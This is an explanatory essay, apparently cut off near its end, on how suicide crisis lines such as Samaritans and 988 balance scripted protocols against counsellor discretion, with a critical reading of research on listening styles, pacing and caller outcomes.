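# Scripted protocols and discretionary listening on suicide crisis lines, and what carries over to AI

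## What happens on a crisis line, and how its work is measured

A crisis line is a telephone, text or chat service that people can contact, usually free and at any hour, when they feel suicidal or cannot cope. A volunteer or paid counsellor talks with them, often only once. The people who run these lines have long disagreed over how much of that conversation to decide in advance. A script sets wording, questions or steps that the helper must follow whatever the caller says, while discretion lets the helper choose what to say or do next based on the caller and the moment. Developers of AI models face the same choice, because people also tell these models about suicidal thoughts.

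### Origins, and who answers

By its own account, the British charity Samaritans began on 2 November 1953, when Chad Varah, a London vicar, took the first call. Varah described the service as "a man willing to listen, with a base and an emergency telephone". At first, volunteers only kept people company while they waited for an appointment with him. Many told the volunteers everything and then felt no need to see Varah. In February 1954 he handed the volunteers the work of supporting callers. The charity now has around 22,000 volunteers. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* (Turkington, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes their listening as respectful, nonjudgemental and nondirective.

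The American lines had more clinical origins. Draper and McKeon (2024), in *The Journey Toward 988*, trace them to the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, which two psychologists and a psychiatrist founded in 1958 to evaluate and treat people in hospital after suicide attempts. As word spread, people in crisis began to ring the centre at all hours. In 1962 it piloted a round-the-clock line staffed by clinicians, and soon turned to volunteers as the more practical choice. By 1971 the United States had more than 200 crisis centres. Over the following decades, many of them came to see their main task as screening callers and referring them to face-to-face care.

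Congress paid for a national network in 2001. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline opened in 2005 and took 46,000 calls in its first year, according to the *988 Lifeline Timeline* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that funds the network. In July 2022 the Lifeline moved to the three-digit number 988. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) counts 23.3 million calls, texts and chats since then, recently more than 600,000 a month.

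Local centres run 988, each with its own staff. Matthews, Holliday and colleagues (2026) surveyed leaders of 159 of the 206 centres for *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. They found that 74% of centres employed only paid counsellors, 25% had both paid staff and volunteers, and one relied only on volunteers. The median centre had 20 counsellors, and 71% of the leaders who answered the question said their centre was understaffed. Most centres also answer other lines, so a counsellor may talk to a suicidal caller after helping someone look for a food bank.

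### One call, from greeting to close

A person who has lost a job and begun to think about suicide dials 988 from a mobile phone. A menu offers the Veterans Crisis Line and a Spanish-language service. If the caller chooses neither, the network sends the call to a nearby centre without giving the counsellor the caller's precise location. A national backup centre answers if nobody local can.

The counsellor greets the caller and tries to make contact, which means building enough trust for the caller to keep talking. Much of this is active listening: reflecting, restating and accepting what the person says so that they explore it and find their own way forward. At some point the counsellor asks about suicide and, if the answer is yes, about intent, plans, past attempts and reasons for living. The counsellor uses this risk assessment to decide what to do. The two then turn to the lost job and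 the coming night, gathering the facts and working out the next step together, which is called collaborative problem-solving. This may lead into a safety plan, a short written list of warning signs, coping strategies, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer. Before closing, the counsellor may suggest a local service and offer a follow-up call, typically 24 to 48 hours later.

Real calls don't follow that order. A caller may announce a plan in the first sentence, or mention it only when saying goodbye. According to Draper and McKeon, about one in four callers brings up suicide. Roughly 2% of Lifeline calls require emergency services, and the network's policy is to send them without the caller's consent only as a last resort. Landline calls to Samaritans averaged about 16 minutes between 2015 and 2018.

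### The scale from script to discretion

Every crisis line scripts some of its work and leaves some to the responder's discretion. Word-for-word scripts are easiest to find before or after the main conversation. Researchers who later phone Lifeline callers read out a standard consent statement, and a Belgian helpline asked callers automated questions before and after they spoke to someone. Lebanon's national helpline has also used fixed wording to assess callers, with items from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a questionnaire with set questions.

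A slightly less scripted approach is to require certain questions but not their wording. The Lifeline has worked this way since 2007. Its standards committee doubted that any single questionnaire would be reliable and valid for assessing suicide risk, so it wrote a framework instead. Counsellors must cover the desire to die, intent, capability and whatever holds the person back, but they choose how and when to ask. These topics are a required minimum for every conversation, and the rest is left to the counsellor's discretion.

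A phase model fixes the order of the work but not its content. The Los Angeles volunteers, for example, first built rapport, then checked on safety, then made a plan with the caller. A taught method fixes even less. Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a course that the Lifeline sponsored for its centres, teaches counsellors skills such as exploring a caller's reasons for living, and leaves them to judge when each skill fits. Free listening, as Samaritans practise it, is the least prescriptive approach.

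Even there, volunteers must follow a rule against directing the caller, so they are not free to give advice. The scale therefore measures how much a service decides in advance, which is separate from the helper's style. A script could consist entirely of reflective phrases, and a helper with complete discretion could be directive, relying on questions, information, suggestions and advice. Evidence that one style is better than another therefore doesn't show whether scripts are better or worse than judgement.

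### Four ways to measure a call

Researchers separate proximal outcomes, the changes seen by the end of the conversation, from distal outcomes, which appear days, weeks or years later. Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of measurement.

In silent monitoring, a trained rater listens to a live call unnoticed and scores the helper and the caller on a fixed form. Brian Mishara's team monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American centres this way. The method covers callers who would never fill in a survey, and the team's raters agreed closely with one another. But two raters can make the same mistake, for instance by assuming that a polite caller is safe, and Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) say in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* that the validity of such measures needs more work. The rater also hears the helper's manner and the caller's reaction together, so a good impression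 of one can affect the score of the other. Raters cannot always remain observers, and on two calls Mishara's team started an emergency rescue because the helper had not.

Helper ratings come from the counsellor who took the call. They are inexpensive to collect and can cover the calls that outsiders find hardest to study, such as 491 Lifeline calls from people at imminent risk. Counsellors may rate their own work too generously, but at a Canadian chat service the user survey gave the more favourable result. Counsellors reported a positive effect in 56% of contacts, while 82.6% of the users who answered the survey said they felt better. The two groups answered different questions about different sets of chats.

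Caller surveys have the advantage of asking the person in distress, but someone who hangs up in anger or leaves with an ambulance crew is unlikely to complete one. Among suicidal users of the Lifeline's chat service who completed a survey, two-thirds found the chat helpful and 45% reported being less suicidal by the end.

Follow-up interviews give callers time to reconsider whether a call helped, but they lose people at every stage. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* that counsellors asked 1,169 suicidal callers for permission to pass on their details, and 900 agreed. The team selected 642 of them, of whom 22 were ineligible, 141 could not be reached and 42 refused. The remaining 437 were interviewed an average of 13 days after the call. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped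 them from killing themselves. But the interviews excluded callers who needed emergency services, whom counsellors did not approach, and anyone who had died since the call. The 88.1% also reflects callers' beliefs about what would have happened without the call, which can't be verified by interviewing them.

A study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec shows how much the choice of measure matters. Silent monitors scored each caller's urgency, meaning how close the caller was to acting on suicidal thoughts. Urgency fell in 16% of calls, rose in 7.8% and did not change in 76%. These results need not contradict the gratitude of the American callers, because someone who calls with passing thoughts of suicide and no plan has little room to improve on an urgency scale but may still be glad to have talked.

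### What the reviews conclude

Hoffberg and colleagues searched for every study published between 1990 and May 2018 that measured whether crisis lines work. They found 33, about half of which measured only proximal outcomes, and rated 80% at high risk of bias and one study at low risk. Many studies had left out the callers at highest risk, and few adequately addressed other explanations for their results. Those that followed callers over time often lost most of them; the Quebec study had one-week data for just 8.7% of its original sample. Most studies had no comparison group, which is a serious gap because people tend to call at their worst moment, and some would have felt calmer half an hour later without a call.

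Only two of the 33 studies were randomised trials, and neither compared people who reached a line with people who did not. One tested the ASIST course for counsellors. The other compared programmes for relatives and friends of suicidal men. It relied on the relatives and friends to report the men's behaviour, had heavy dropout, and contained errors in its tables. Hoffberg and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low, but judged that the findings give initial support to crisis lines and justify keeping them.

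Later reviews have added studies without changing that verdict. Medical Xpress' *Gaps exist in studying impact of mental health hotlines* (2022) describes a review of 53 American studies, of which only six assessed hotlines as interventions. The newest review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), covers research up to September 2025 and includes 16 studies of help by phone or text. Spahn and colleagues found consistent gains from talking to a counsellor across countries as different as Taiwan, Lebanon and Belgium, and they call the evidence robust. However, they did not formally appraise the quality of the studies, and the four that they label as randomised trials all tested web pages or online messages. Agreement among many uncontrolled studies makes it more believable that callers feel better by the end of a call,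 but without control groups the studies cannot show how much of that change the call produced.

### Why deaths are so hard to use as an outcome

A trial that counted deaths would settle more, and arithmetic is the first obstacle. The one low-risk study in the 2020 review matched older users of a Hong Kong helpline to coroners' records and found 86.3 suicides per 100,000 among the men. That is 2.6 times the rate for older men in general, which reflects who uses the helpline and does not mean that it harms them. Even at this raised rate, 10,000 callers followed for a year would include about nine deaths. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of callers needed in each arm is roughly

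n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly death rates under the two ways of answering. If the better way prevented a fifth of deaths, each arm would need about 409,000 callers. If it prevented half, about 55,000 would do.

988 receives that many contacts in a month, so the trial could find enough callers, but other problems rule it out. The investigators would have to identify callers to match them to death records, and many people call because they can stay anonymous. Researchers in Hong Kong could do the matching because the helpline's records included identity card numbers. Leaving half the calls unanswered would also be unethical, so the trial would have to compare two ways of answering, and any difference between them is probably small. Finally, people call more than once. Samaritans' system sends each call to the next free volunteer, wherever that volunteer is,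 so repeat callers would soon experience both ways of answering.

Researchers have therefore turned to population figures. An April 2026 study in *JAMA* projected suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 from earlier trends and compared them with the deaths recorded from 988's launch to the end of 2024. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 deaths against an expected 39,901. Deaths fell 18.2% below projection in the states where answered calls rose most, as one would expect if the calls helped. But they also fell 10.6% below projection in the states with low uptake, so part of the decline may well have other causes. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths* (2026) notes that the researchers could not say for certain that 988 was the sole cause. It is also impossible to tell from a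 national total what counsellors should say.

### When the caller shapes the helper

Most of the evidence on that question consists of correlations between what helpers do and how callers fare, and such correlations can arise because the caller's state shapes what the helper does. If the caller who has lost a job grows calmer after five minutes, for whatever reason, the counsellor has room to reflect feelings, explore reasons for living and draw up a plan. If the caller stays drunk, hostile or silent, the same counsellor falls back on short questions and instructions. A rater who scores both calls will find warmth and joint planning alongside improvement, and a directive style alongside failure, even if neither style made any difference.

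This problem is common in the field. On a Canadian text line, longer exchanges were associated with fuller planning and better ratings, but people who are starting to feel better may write more. In the interviews by Gould and colleagues, callers who said their counsellor showed more empathy and did more problem-solving also thought the call was more effective. But the callers made both judgements themselves, days later, and relief at having got through the crisis could have raised both.

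Adjusting for the caller's state at the start of the call helps a little, but it misses later changes in mood. It is better to relate the helper's early behaviour to how the caller fares afterwards, since later improvement cannot have caused earlier behaviour. However, some callers may be easier to help from the start, which could affect both the helper's behaviour and the outcome. The strongest approach is for researchers to vary the helper's behaviour themselves, as in the ASIST trial, which randomised when centres received the training.

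## Listening style and how calls turn out

The three main studies of helping style on crisis lines were all observational, and their results seem to disagree. In the Quebec study, calls turned out somewhat better when volunteers were less directive. A later American study linked empathy to better outcomes but found no such link for active listening. In the third study's interviews, suicidal callers who rated their counsellor highly on connection, problem-solving or safety also reported better results. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team counted as listening and in who did the judging.

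### Accepting, questioning and advising

The Quebec study grew out of an argument at the Montreal suicide prevention centre over whether to teach volunteers a particular method. Brian Mishara, a psychologist who advised the centre as a volunteer, looked for research comparing styles and found none. Most earlier researchers had checked whether helpers completed certain tasks, such as collecting information about the caller or developing a plan. Several others had rated helpers by the ideas of Carl Rogers, who wanted therapists to be warm and accepting and to let the client lead. Helpers often scored poorly on these ratings. None of the researchers had checked whether callers did better with the helpers who scored well.

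*Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers* (Mishara and Daigle, 1997) draws on 617 calls to the Montreal centre and a smaller one in Sherbrooke. Five graduate students listened to the calls unnoticed in 1988 and 1990. The ethics committees forbade recording, so the students had to sort each response into one of 20 categories as they heard it. A response was everything the volunteer said between two remarks by the caller, and the 110 volunteers produced 66,953 of them. When two observers coded the same call, they agreed on 86% of responses. In the average call, 34% of responses expressed acceptance, 26% investigated the caller's situation and 15% gave information, suggestions or advice.

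A cluster analysis then sorted the calls into two groups by their mix of responses. In the larger group of 391 calls, which the researchers labelled Rogerian, volunteers used more acceptance, approval and unfinished sentences such as "You felt…". In the other 226 calls, volunteers investigated and advised more, so the researchers labelled these directive. Volunteers in the directive calls also talked more about themselves and used more reflection, even though reflection is usually associated with Rogers.

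The observers rated each caller's depressed mood at the start and end of the call. The volunteers rated urgency, meaning how likely the caller was to attempt suicide within two days. The centres' files showed whether the caller had agreed not to attempt suicide and to take some further step, such as staying in contact.

| Outcome | Rogerian calls | Directive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood fell | 16% | 10% |
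| Urgency fell | 28% | 25% |
| Caller made an agreement | 72% | 61% |
| Caller hung up early | 11% | 20% |

The difference in urgency could be due to chance. The difference in mood is statistically significant but amounts to about six calls in every hundred, since mood did not change in 85% of all calls. Observers and volunteers rarely saw a caller get worse. The centres knew of three callers who attempted suicide after their calls. All three had received Rogerian calls, but chance alone would produce that pattern about one time in four.

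The gap in agreements looks larger, but hang-ups explain a good part of it, since a caller who hangs up cannot agree to anything. Volunteers also assessed risk near the start, so a call that broke off early would have been mostly questions and could have counted as directive for that reason alone. Without the hang-ups, the agreement rates are about 81% and 76%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Mishara and Daigle repeated their grouping without the calls of a minute or less and found basically the same two styles, but many broken-off calls would have lasted longer than that. Heavy questioning may have driven some callers away, in which case leaving out the hang-ups would hide real harm.

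Repeat callers made up a quarter of the 263 people who called, but the published rates imply that they made roughly two-thirds of the calls. Mishara and Daigle divided the calls into thirds by how much the volunteer used the Rogerian responses, then compared results for repeat and non-repeat callers. Depressed mood improved more in the middle and top thirds for both groups. For urgency and agreements, greater use was associated with better results only among non-repeat callers.

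Mishara and Daigle suggest that one conversation can do little about difficulties that have lasted for years. Repeat callers also made agreements in 79% of their calls, compared with 49% for other callers, which left less room for style to make a difference. They may have made more agreements just because they knew how a call was supposed to end. The statistical tests treated every call as a separate case even though many came from the same people, so all these results are less certain than they appear.

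Both centres expected volunteers to assess risk and urgency and to seek an agreement, so even the most Rogerian calls contained directive questions and suggestions. The study therefore compared calls with more and less acceptance, all of which included a required minimum of direction. Mishara and Daigle warned against taking it as an argument for dropping the directive questions.

### Counting techniques and rating empathy

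A decade later Mishara's team published the American silent-monitoring study. It analysed outcomes for 1,431 crisis calls out of the 2,611, and many of these callers were not known to be suicidal. The monitors recorded what helpers did and judged their empathy and respect. The team then grouped the helpers' techniques into broader scales using factor analysis, which finds behaviours that tend to occur together.

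Callers did better and were less likely to hang up when the helper showed more empathy and respect, was supportive and made good contact, or worked with them on the problem. Active listening was not significantly related to better outcomes. *Summary of Research and Evaluation of Crisis Helplines* (2013), from the Lifeline Research Foundation, the research arm of an Australian crisis line, adds that callers cried more when helpers used active listening. It lists the behaviours on the scale for supportiveness, which included validating feelings, giving moral support, reframing the problem, talking about one's own experiences and offering to call back.

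These details remove much of the conflict with the Quebec findings. The better Quebec calls contained more acceptance and approval, which resemble the validation and moral support in the American scale. Reflection, which is central to most definitions of active listening, was more common in the Quebec calls that turned out slightly worse. Accepting what callers said went with better outcomes in both studies, and neither found a benefit from reflecting it back. Helpers' talk about themselves counted as directive in one study and supportive in the other, so those labels are a poor guide to what helpers did.

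Counting how often counsellors use a technique is also different from rating their empathy. Suppose the caller who has lost a job says, "I can't face telling my wife." One counsellor answers, "You're dreading that conversation," and the caller begins to describe it. Another says, "So you're feeling upset," for the fourth time, and the caller goes quiet. Each reply counts as one reflection, but a monitor rating empathy would probably score the two counsellors very differently.

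*Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services* counts 236 interpretations, remarks in which a crisis counsellor offered a reading of the situation, across 125 written conversations. Each counts the same, whatever the person said next. In one conversation, a person described caregivers who screamed and said hurtful things about the person's gender identity and sexual orientation. The counsellor replied that it sounded hard to be happy living with people like that. The person had not openly mentioned being unhappy, but went on to disclose active suicidal thoughts.

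Counting reflections does have an advantage over rating empathy, because the caller's relief can influence the rating but not whether a statement counts as a reflection. The American result for active listening could mean that active listening does little, or that it helps only when the helper does it well, which a measure of quantity would miss. Helpers may also have used active listening most with the callers in the worst distress, in which case the crying was a cause of the listening as well as a result of it.

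Monitors judged 15.6% of the calls to be below minimum standards, for reasons that included a lack of empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide. With calls like these in the data, empathy could predict outcomes mainly because it separates bad helpers from adequate ones. If so, the correlation is a good reason to screen out hostile or indifferent helpers, and Mishara's team did advise centres to recruit for empathy and respect. It is weaker evidence that helpers who are already kind should try to sound kinder.

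The two studies also differ in risk assessment. Helpers in Quebec were required to ask risk questions as well as listen, whereas in about half of the American calls the helper never asked about suicide. More listening could therefore have added to an assessment in Quebec and replaced one in the American study, but neither study tested this.

According to the Lifeline Research Foundation, the American observers thought callers did best when helpers blended directive and non-directive approaches to suit the call. That finding is partly circular, because an observer who has just heard a call end well is likely to conclude that the blend suited it. About one caller in ten ended the call more apprehensive, sad, hopeless or confused, according to the same summary.

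### What callers credit

Gould and colleagues conducted 437 interviews with callers about calls to 12 Lifeline centres between April 2020 and August 2021. Callers rated the counsellor on 12 items, from "not at all" to "a lot". Five items measured connection, for example whether the counsellor had made them feel less alone or had seemed distracted. Three measured problem-solving, including whether the counsellor had treated them as a partner. Four concerned safety: exploring suicidal thoughts, judging the danger accurately, finding ways to stay safe and connecting the caller with reasons for living.

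The interviewers then asked about three outcomes. Since the call, 40.8% of callers had again thought of killing themselves. About 70% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, and 72% said it had helped a lot. Hardly anyone reported that the call had failed or done harm, so for the last two outcomes the researchers could only compare "a lot" with "a little" and could not explain why a call goes badly.

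The table gives odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely with a higher rating or a referral, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely.

| Counsellor's behaviour, as the caller reported it | Suicidal thoughts returned | Call did a lot to stop suicide | Call helped a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, per step | 0.76 | 1.64 | 2.09 |
| Problem-solving, per step | 0.87 | 1.48 | 1.73 |
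| Safety assessment, per step | 0.87 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Gave a referral | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.07 |

All nine results for the three scales are statistically significant, and none of the results for referral is. Each step up a scale multiplies the odds of a caller saying that the call helped a lot by 2.09 for connection, 1.73 for problem-solving and 1.55 for safety assessment, but a step on one scale is not equivalent to a step on another. Callers rated connection so highly, at an average of 13.85 out of 15, that the researchers merged every score from 0 to 12 into one level. That left four levels for connection and eight for each of the other scales, so moving from the bottom to the top takes three steps for connection and seven for the others. Over the whole scale, the odds rise about ninefold for connection (2.09³), 46-fold for problem-solving (1.73⁷) and 21-fold for safety assessment (1.55⁷),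 which puts connection last instead of first. Neither order shows which skill matters most, because both depend on how the researchers merged the scores.

The scales are also hard to tell apart. Problem-solving and safety assessment correlated at 0.71, and connection correlated at 0.56 with each. The researchers tested each scale in a separate model, so it is unclear from the results whether problem-solving adds anything once a caller feels connected. A caller who simply liked the counsellor might have given high marks on all 12 items.

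Gould and colleagues acknowledge that people who found a call helpful will tend to praise the counsellor. They think it more notable that higher ratings were also associated with fewer returning suicidal thoughts. This is their most informative result, because it concerns the days after the call rather than callers' opinions of it. But callers reported those thoughts in the same interview in which they rated the counsellor, and someone who has become suicidal again may remember the counsellor less warmly.

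Suicidal thoughts returned in 51.6% of callers who had been extremely likely to act on them when they called, compared with 27.9% of those who had been not at all likely to. The researchers did not adjust for this difference, reasoning that counsellors were trying to change exactly these feelings and an adjustment could remove part of their effect. That is a reasonable concern, but without the adjustment, it remains possible that less desperate callers found their counsellors easier to work with and would have had fewer suicidal thoughts anyway. Thoughts also returned more often in callers who were already in treatment (50.3%, compared with 32.6% of those who were not), which Gould and colleagues attribute to more chronic problems.

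How interviewers ask a question also greatly affects callers' answers. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) followed up 380 suicidal callers within three weeks, and 43% had been suicidal again, about the same share as in the later interviews. Its interviewers invited callers to reflect on the call without asking whether it had stopped them from killing themselves, and 11.6% said it had kept them from killing or harming themselves. When interviewers in 2020 and 2021 asked directly, 88.1% said the call had stopped them at least a little. The groups of callers differed, but the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap.

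About half of the later callers remembered getting a referral for mental health care. Referrals were not associated with outcomes, but this is weak evidence that they are useless. For returning thoughts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.35, which allows for a sizeable benefit or a moderate harm. Counsellors may also have referred the callers with the most serious problems, which would hide a benefit. The interviews also took place an average of 13 days after the call, which is early for treatment to have had an effect. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) followed callers whom staff had not considered suicidal. Only about a third of those with a mental health referral had acted on it by the follow-up.

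Making a plan was somewhat more closely associated with good outcomes. Among callers who had made a plan for any future crisis, 73.4% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of those who had not. Callers who made a plan for the hours after the call tended to find the call more helpful. Neither kind of plan was significantly associated with whether suicidal thoughts returned.

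### How a call comes to sound scripted

The 2007 follow-ups give callers' own accounts of what they heard as warmth, which ratings cannot capture. Suicidal callers said it helped that counsellors were warm, patient and willing to listen, and let them talk and clarify their options. Non-suicidal callers remembered empathic helpers who calmed them down and helped them see what they could do. Both groups valued being heard and also mentioned help with what to do next.

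Bad calls are easier to study in longer interviews. For *Put your personality into the call* (2024), Trail, O'Gorman and colleagues interviewed 16 Australian men aged 19 to 71 who had used helplines. Will suspected that his counsellor was reading aloud, and joked, "Whatever you're reading from, just email that to me and we'll move on." Phil, 71, said his counsellor sounded like someone taking a grocery order, and he did not intend to call again. Henry, who was already anxious, gave his name and asked for the counsellor's, but was told that staff were not allowed to give theirs. He said he never felt heard during the call.

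Young American adults made similar complaints about text lines in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026), which draws on interviews with 39 people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. One described the conversations as "repetitive and scripted" and another as "the same deal every time". Phoebe, a participant, compared them to customer service chatbots. She had talked to enough counsellors to recognise the general script, which suggests that wording a first-time texter finds natural may sound scripted to someone who has texted before. Bernadette wanted the counsellor to acknowledge the specifics of what she had shared, and felt that the counsellor had not fully read it. Others disliked receiving a list of resources too early, or when they had not wanted one.

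Interviews like these show what can put callers off, but not how often it happens. The Australian men answered advertisements, and people with a strong grievance may be keener to take part. Most of the callers Gould and colleagues interviewed rated their counsellors close to the maximum for connection. The callers who complained objected to replies that could have gone to anyone, but callers cannot see whether such replies come from a script. A counsellor with complete discretion may use stock phrases at the end of a long shift, while another may ask every required question in words that fit the conversation.

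Henry wanted counsellors to repeat back the particular circumstances that had upset him, which is active listening done attentively. Joe, aged 29, liked it when a counsellor picked up a minor detail and turned it into a joke or a question about his studies. Several men wanted some sense of the person they were talking to, and Trail and colleagues suggest that services explore letting counsellors disclose a little about themselves, perhaps including a first name or a pseudonym. They point out that callers in the American monitoring study did better when helpers shared a personal experience to convey understanding.

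But the men wanted more than listening. Yuan said that "listening is great, but what's after listening". Andrew had been too distressed to think clearly and wanted someone to tell him what to do. Stewart felt that he had begun to engage well with the counsellor when the time limit abruptly ended the call. He was left with raw emotions and thought he might have been worse off than before he rang. His experience may be an example of the pattern the American monitors found, in which listening brings out feelings without bringing relief.

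Joe resented a counsellor who recommended calling an ambulance as soon as Joe mentioned suicidal thoughts, before asking what was wrong. But he also saw a use for fixed questions. He thought some men would need a "shopping list" of prompts about work, money and relationships, because picking up the phone is easier than starting to explain.

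## When to listen and when to solve problems

Several of the Australian men's complaints were about timing. Joe heard about ambulances before anyone had asked what was wrong, and Stewart's call ended just as he began to open up. An average over the whole call doesn't measure timing. A counsellor who listens for fifteen minutes and then plans for fifteen gets the same score as one who plans first, although planning first makes the caller judge a plan before explaining the problem.

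### From listening to planning

In *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021) coded 269 online chats at a crisis centre in British Columbia to track helping style from turn to turn. The clients were all adults who said they were suicidal, were using the centre for the first time and chatted for at least half an hour. Coders assigned each clause the counsellor wrote to one of 21 behaviours, each classed as either active listening or collaborative problem-solving. Active listening included reassurance, restatement and most open questions. Collaborative problem-solving included closed questions, information and direct guidance, including plain instructions.

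The coders judged 202 chats to be resolved because the person's distress or suicidal thoughts had clearly eased. In the other 67, neither had eased, or the person turned down a referral, called the chat unhelpful or left despite the counsellor's protests. No coder judged both style and outcome in the same chat, which avoids one weakness of silent monitoring.

About 94% of the variation in style was within chats and only 6% was between them, so counsellors did not divide neatly into listeners and problem-solvers. But much of the variation within chats was irregular, because a turn with a single clause can only score 0% or 100%. A steady trend over time accounted for little more than a tenth of the variation within chats.

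| Share of active listening | Resolved chats | Unresolved chats |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the chat | 63% | 67% |
| First turn | 88% | 84% |
| Turn 30 (worked out from the fitted curves) | about 46% | about 51% |
| End of the fitted curve | 9% | 46% |

In resolved chats, counsellors moved from listening to problem-solving throughout, though more slowly in the middle. In unresolved chats, they moved more slowly from the start. Listening levelled off at about 40% around turn 60 and then rose a little, but problem-solving still made up the larger share at the end.

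That late reversal is the study's best-known result and its least secure. The 67 unresolved chats averaged about 30 turns, so few can have reached turn 60. The type of curve the researchers fitted to these chats also has to reverse direction somewhere if it runs long enough. The data better support the more modest finding that counsellors in unresolved chats shifted towards problem-solving more slowly, and that the two groups were about five percentage points apart by the length of an average chat.

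### Two readings of the turn

Cox and colleagues suggest that counsellors in the unresolved chats began solving problems before they had built a strong enough relationship, then noticed the strain and went back to listening too late to repair it. A harsher reading is that people who needed a plan for the night got more reflection instead. The slower shift to problem-solving in these chats fits poorly with the idea that counsellors rushed, although they may still have moved too fast for the particular people they were talking to.

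The other reading reverses cause and effect. Suppose the counsellor suggests that the person who has lost a job spend the evening with a brother, and the person answers that there is no point. A good counsellor will probably drop the suggestion and respond to the hopelessness, which the coders would record as a return to listening. If the person had liked the idea, they might have spent the next ten turns discussing when to ring the brother and what to say, which would count as problem-solving. Cox and colleagues accept that clients influence the course of a chat, and name hopelessness and persistent suicidal thoughts as possible obstacles.

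The study's definition of outcomes makes this second reading more likely. A chat could be classed as unresolved because the person turned down a referral, and that refusal also leaves the counsellor with less to plan. The study does not support a rule against going back to listening, since doing so may be the right response to a refusal. To tell which reading is right, researchers would need to observe different counsellors in the same situation.

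### The same opening, different replies

Large text services make such comparisons possible because they keep a written record of every conversation. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) covers 80,885 conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer by text. Afterwards the service asked texters whether they felt better, the same or worse, and 19.2% replied. Of the 113 counsellors with enough rated conversations, the researchers compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. Texters felt better after 66% to 86% of each top counsellor's rated conversations, compared with 42% to 59% for each counsellor in the bottom group.

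The researchers then grouped texters' first descriptions of their problem by wording, and looked at how counsellors answered nearly identical ones.

| First reply to a similar opening | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Checked understanding ("that sounds like…") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Checked for suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanked the texter | 6.3% | 2.4% |
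| Used tentative words such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |

On this evidence, the more successful counsellors did more of what training materials recommend, but their wording was less generic. Their replies were less similar to other counsellors' and repeated fewer of the texter's own words. They followed common patterns but chose new wording for each person, which is how a required minimum is supposed to work.

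The more successful counsellors also seemed to adapt more. Althoff and colleagues split each conversation into fifths and pooled the words used by each group of counsellors. For each group, they measured how much the vocabulary differed between conversations that ended well and those that ended badly. The gap widened as conversations went on, especially for the successful group. The researchers take this as a sign that these counsellors notice when a conversation is going badly and change course. That is plausible, but the changes weren't enough to make texters feel better in the conversations that ended badly.

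To study pacing, the team trained a statistical model to divide conversations into stages. The version with five stages was the easiest to interpret: introductions, presenting the problem, exploring it, solving it and wrapping up. More successful counsellors spent less time on presenting the problem and a larger share of the conversation on solving it, which agrees with the findings on resolved chats in British Columbia. However, the model only allowed conversations to move forwards through the stages, so it could not have detected a return to listening.

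These differences only modestly predict how a single conversation will turn out. A model given only the counsellor's messages from the first 80% of a conversation scored 0.65 at telling good outcomes from bad, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the texter's messages raised the score to 0.71.

### Moving forwards or staying with what was said

In later work on the same service, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, measured pacing phrase by phrase. A question about whether someone has "confided to anyone" can come after almost any message, but it draws a narrow set of answers, such as a sister or a friend. "Sounds frustrating" works the other way round, because it follows a narrow set of complaints and can lead anywhere. For each phrase, the researchers calculated how widely the texters' messages before it varied (σ_before)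 and how widely the messages after it varied (σ_after). Its orientation is the difference:

Ω = σ_before − σ_after

Phrases with positive scores push the conversation forwards, and those with negative scores stay with what the texter has said. About two-thirds of counsellors' phrases had negative scores. Messages became more forward-looking as conversations went on, in line with the service's training.

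Texters were more likely to call a conversation helpful when the counsellor stayed more with what they had said. A counsellor can do this and still reach problem-solving sooner, as Althoff found successful counsellors do, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. During problem-solving, for instance, the counsellor may affirm an idea the texter has just proposed. Among messages of more than one sentence, 52% contained one sentence that responded to what had already been said and another that moved the conversation forward. The two teams also measured different outcomes, and people can find a conversation helpful without feeling better.

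A more important difference is that everyone in the British Columbia study was suicidal, while Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil left out every conversation with a risk assessment when they analysed helpfulness. Their result is therefore limited evidence about suicidal texters.

These are still correlations, and an easy texter can make any counsellor look skilful. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, reduced this problem in two ways. Crisis Text Line assigns texters to counsellors at random within a shift, so they compared counsellors who worked the same shifts. They also measured each counsellor's habits in one half of the conversations and the results in the other half, so that the same easy texter could not improve both.

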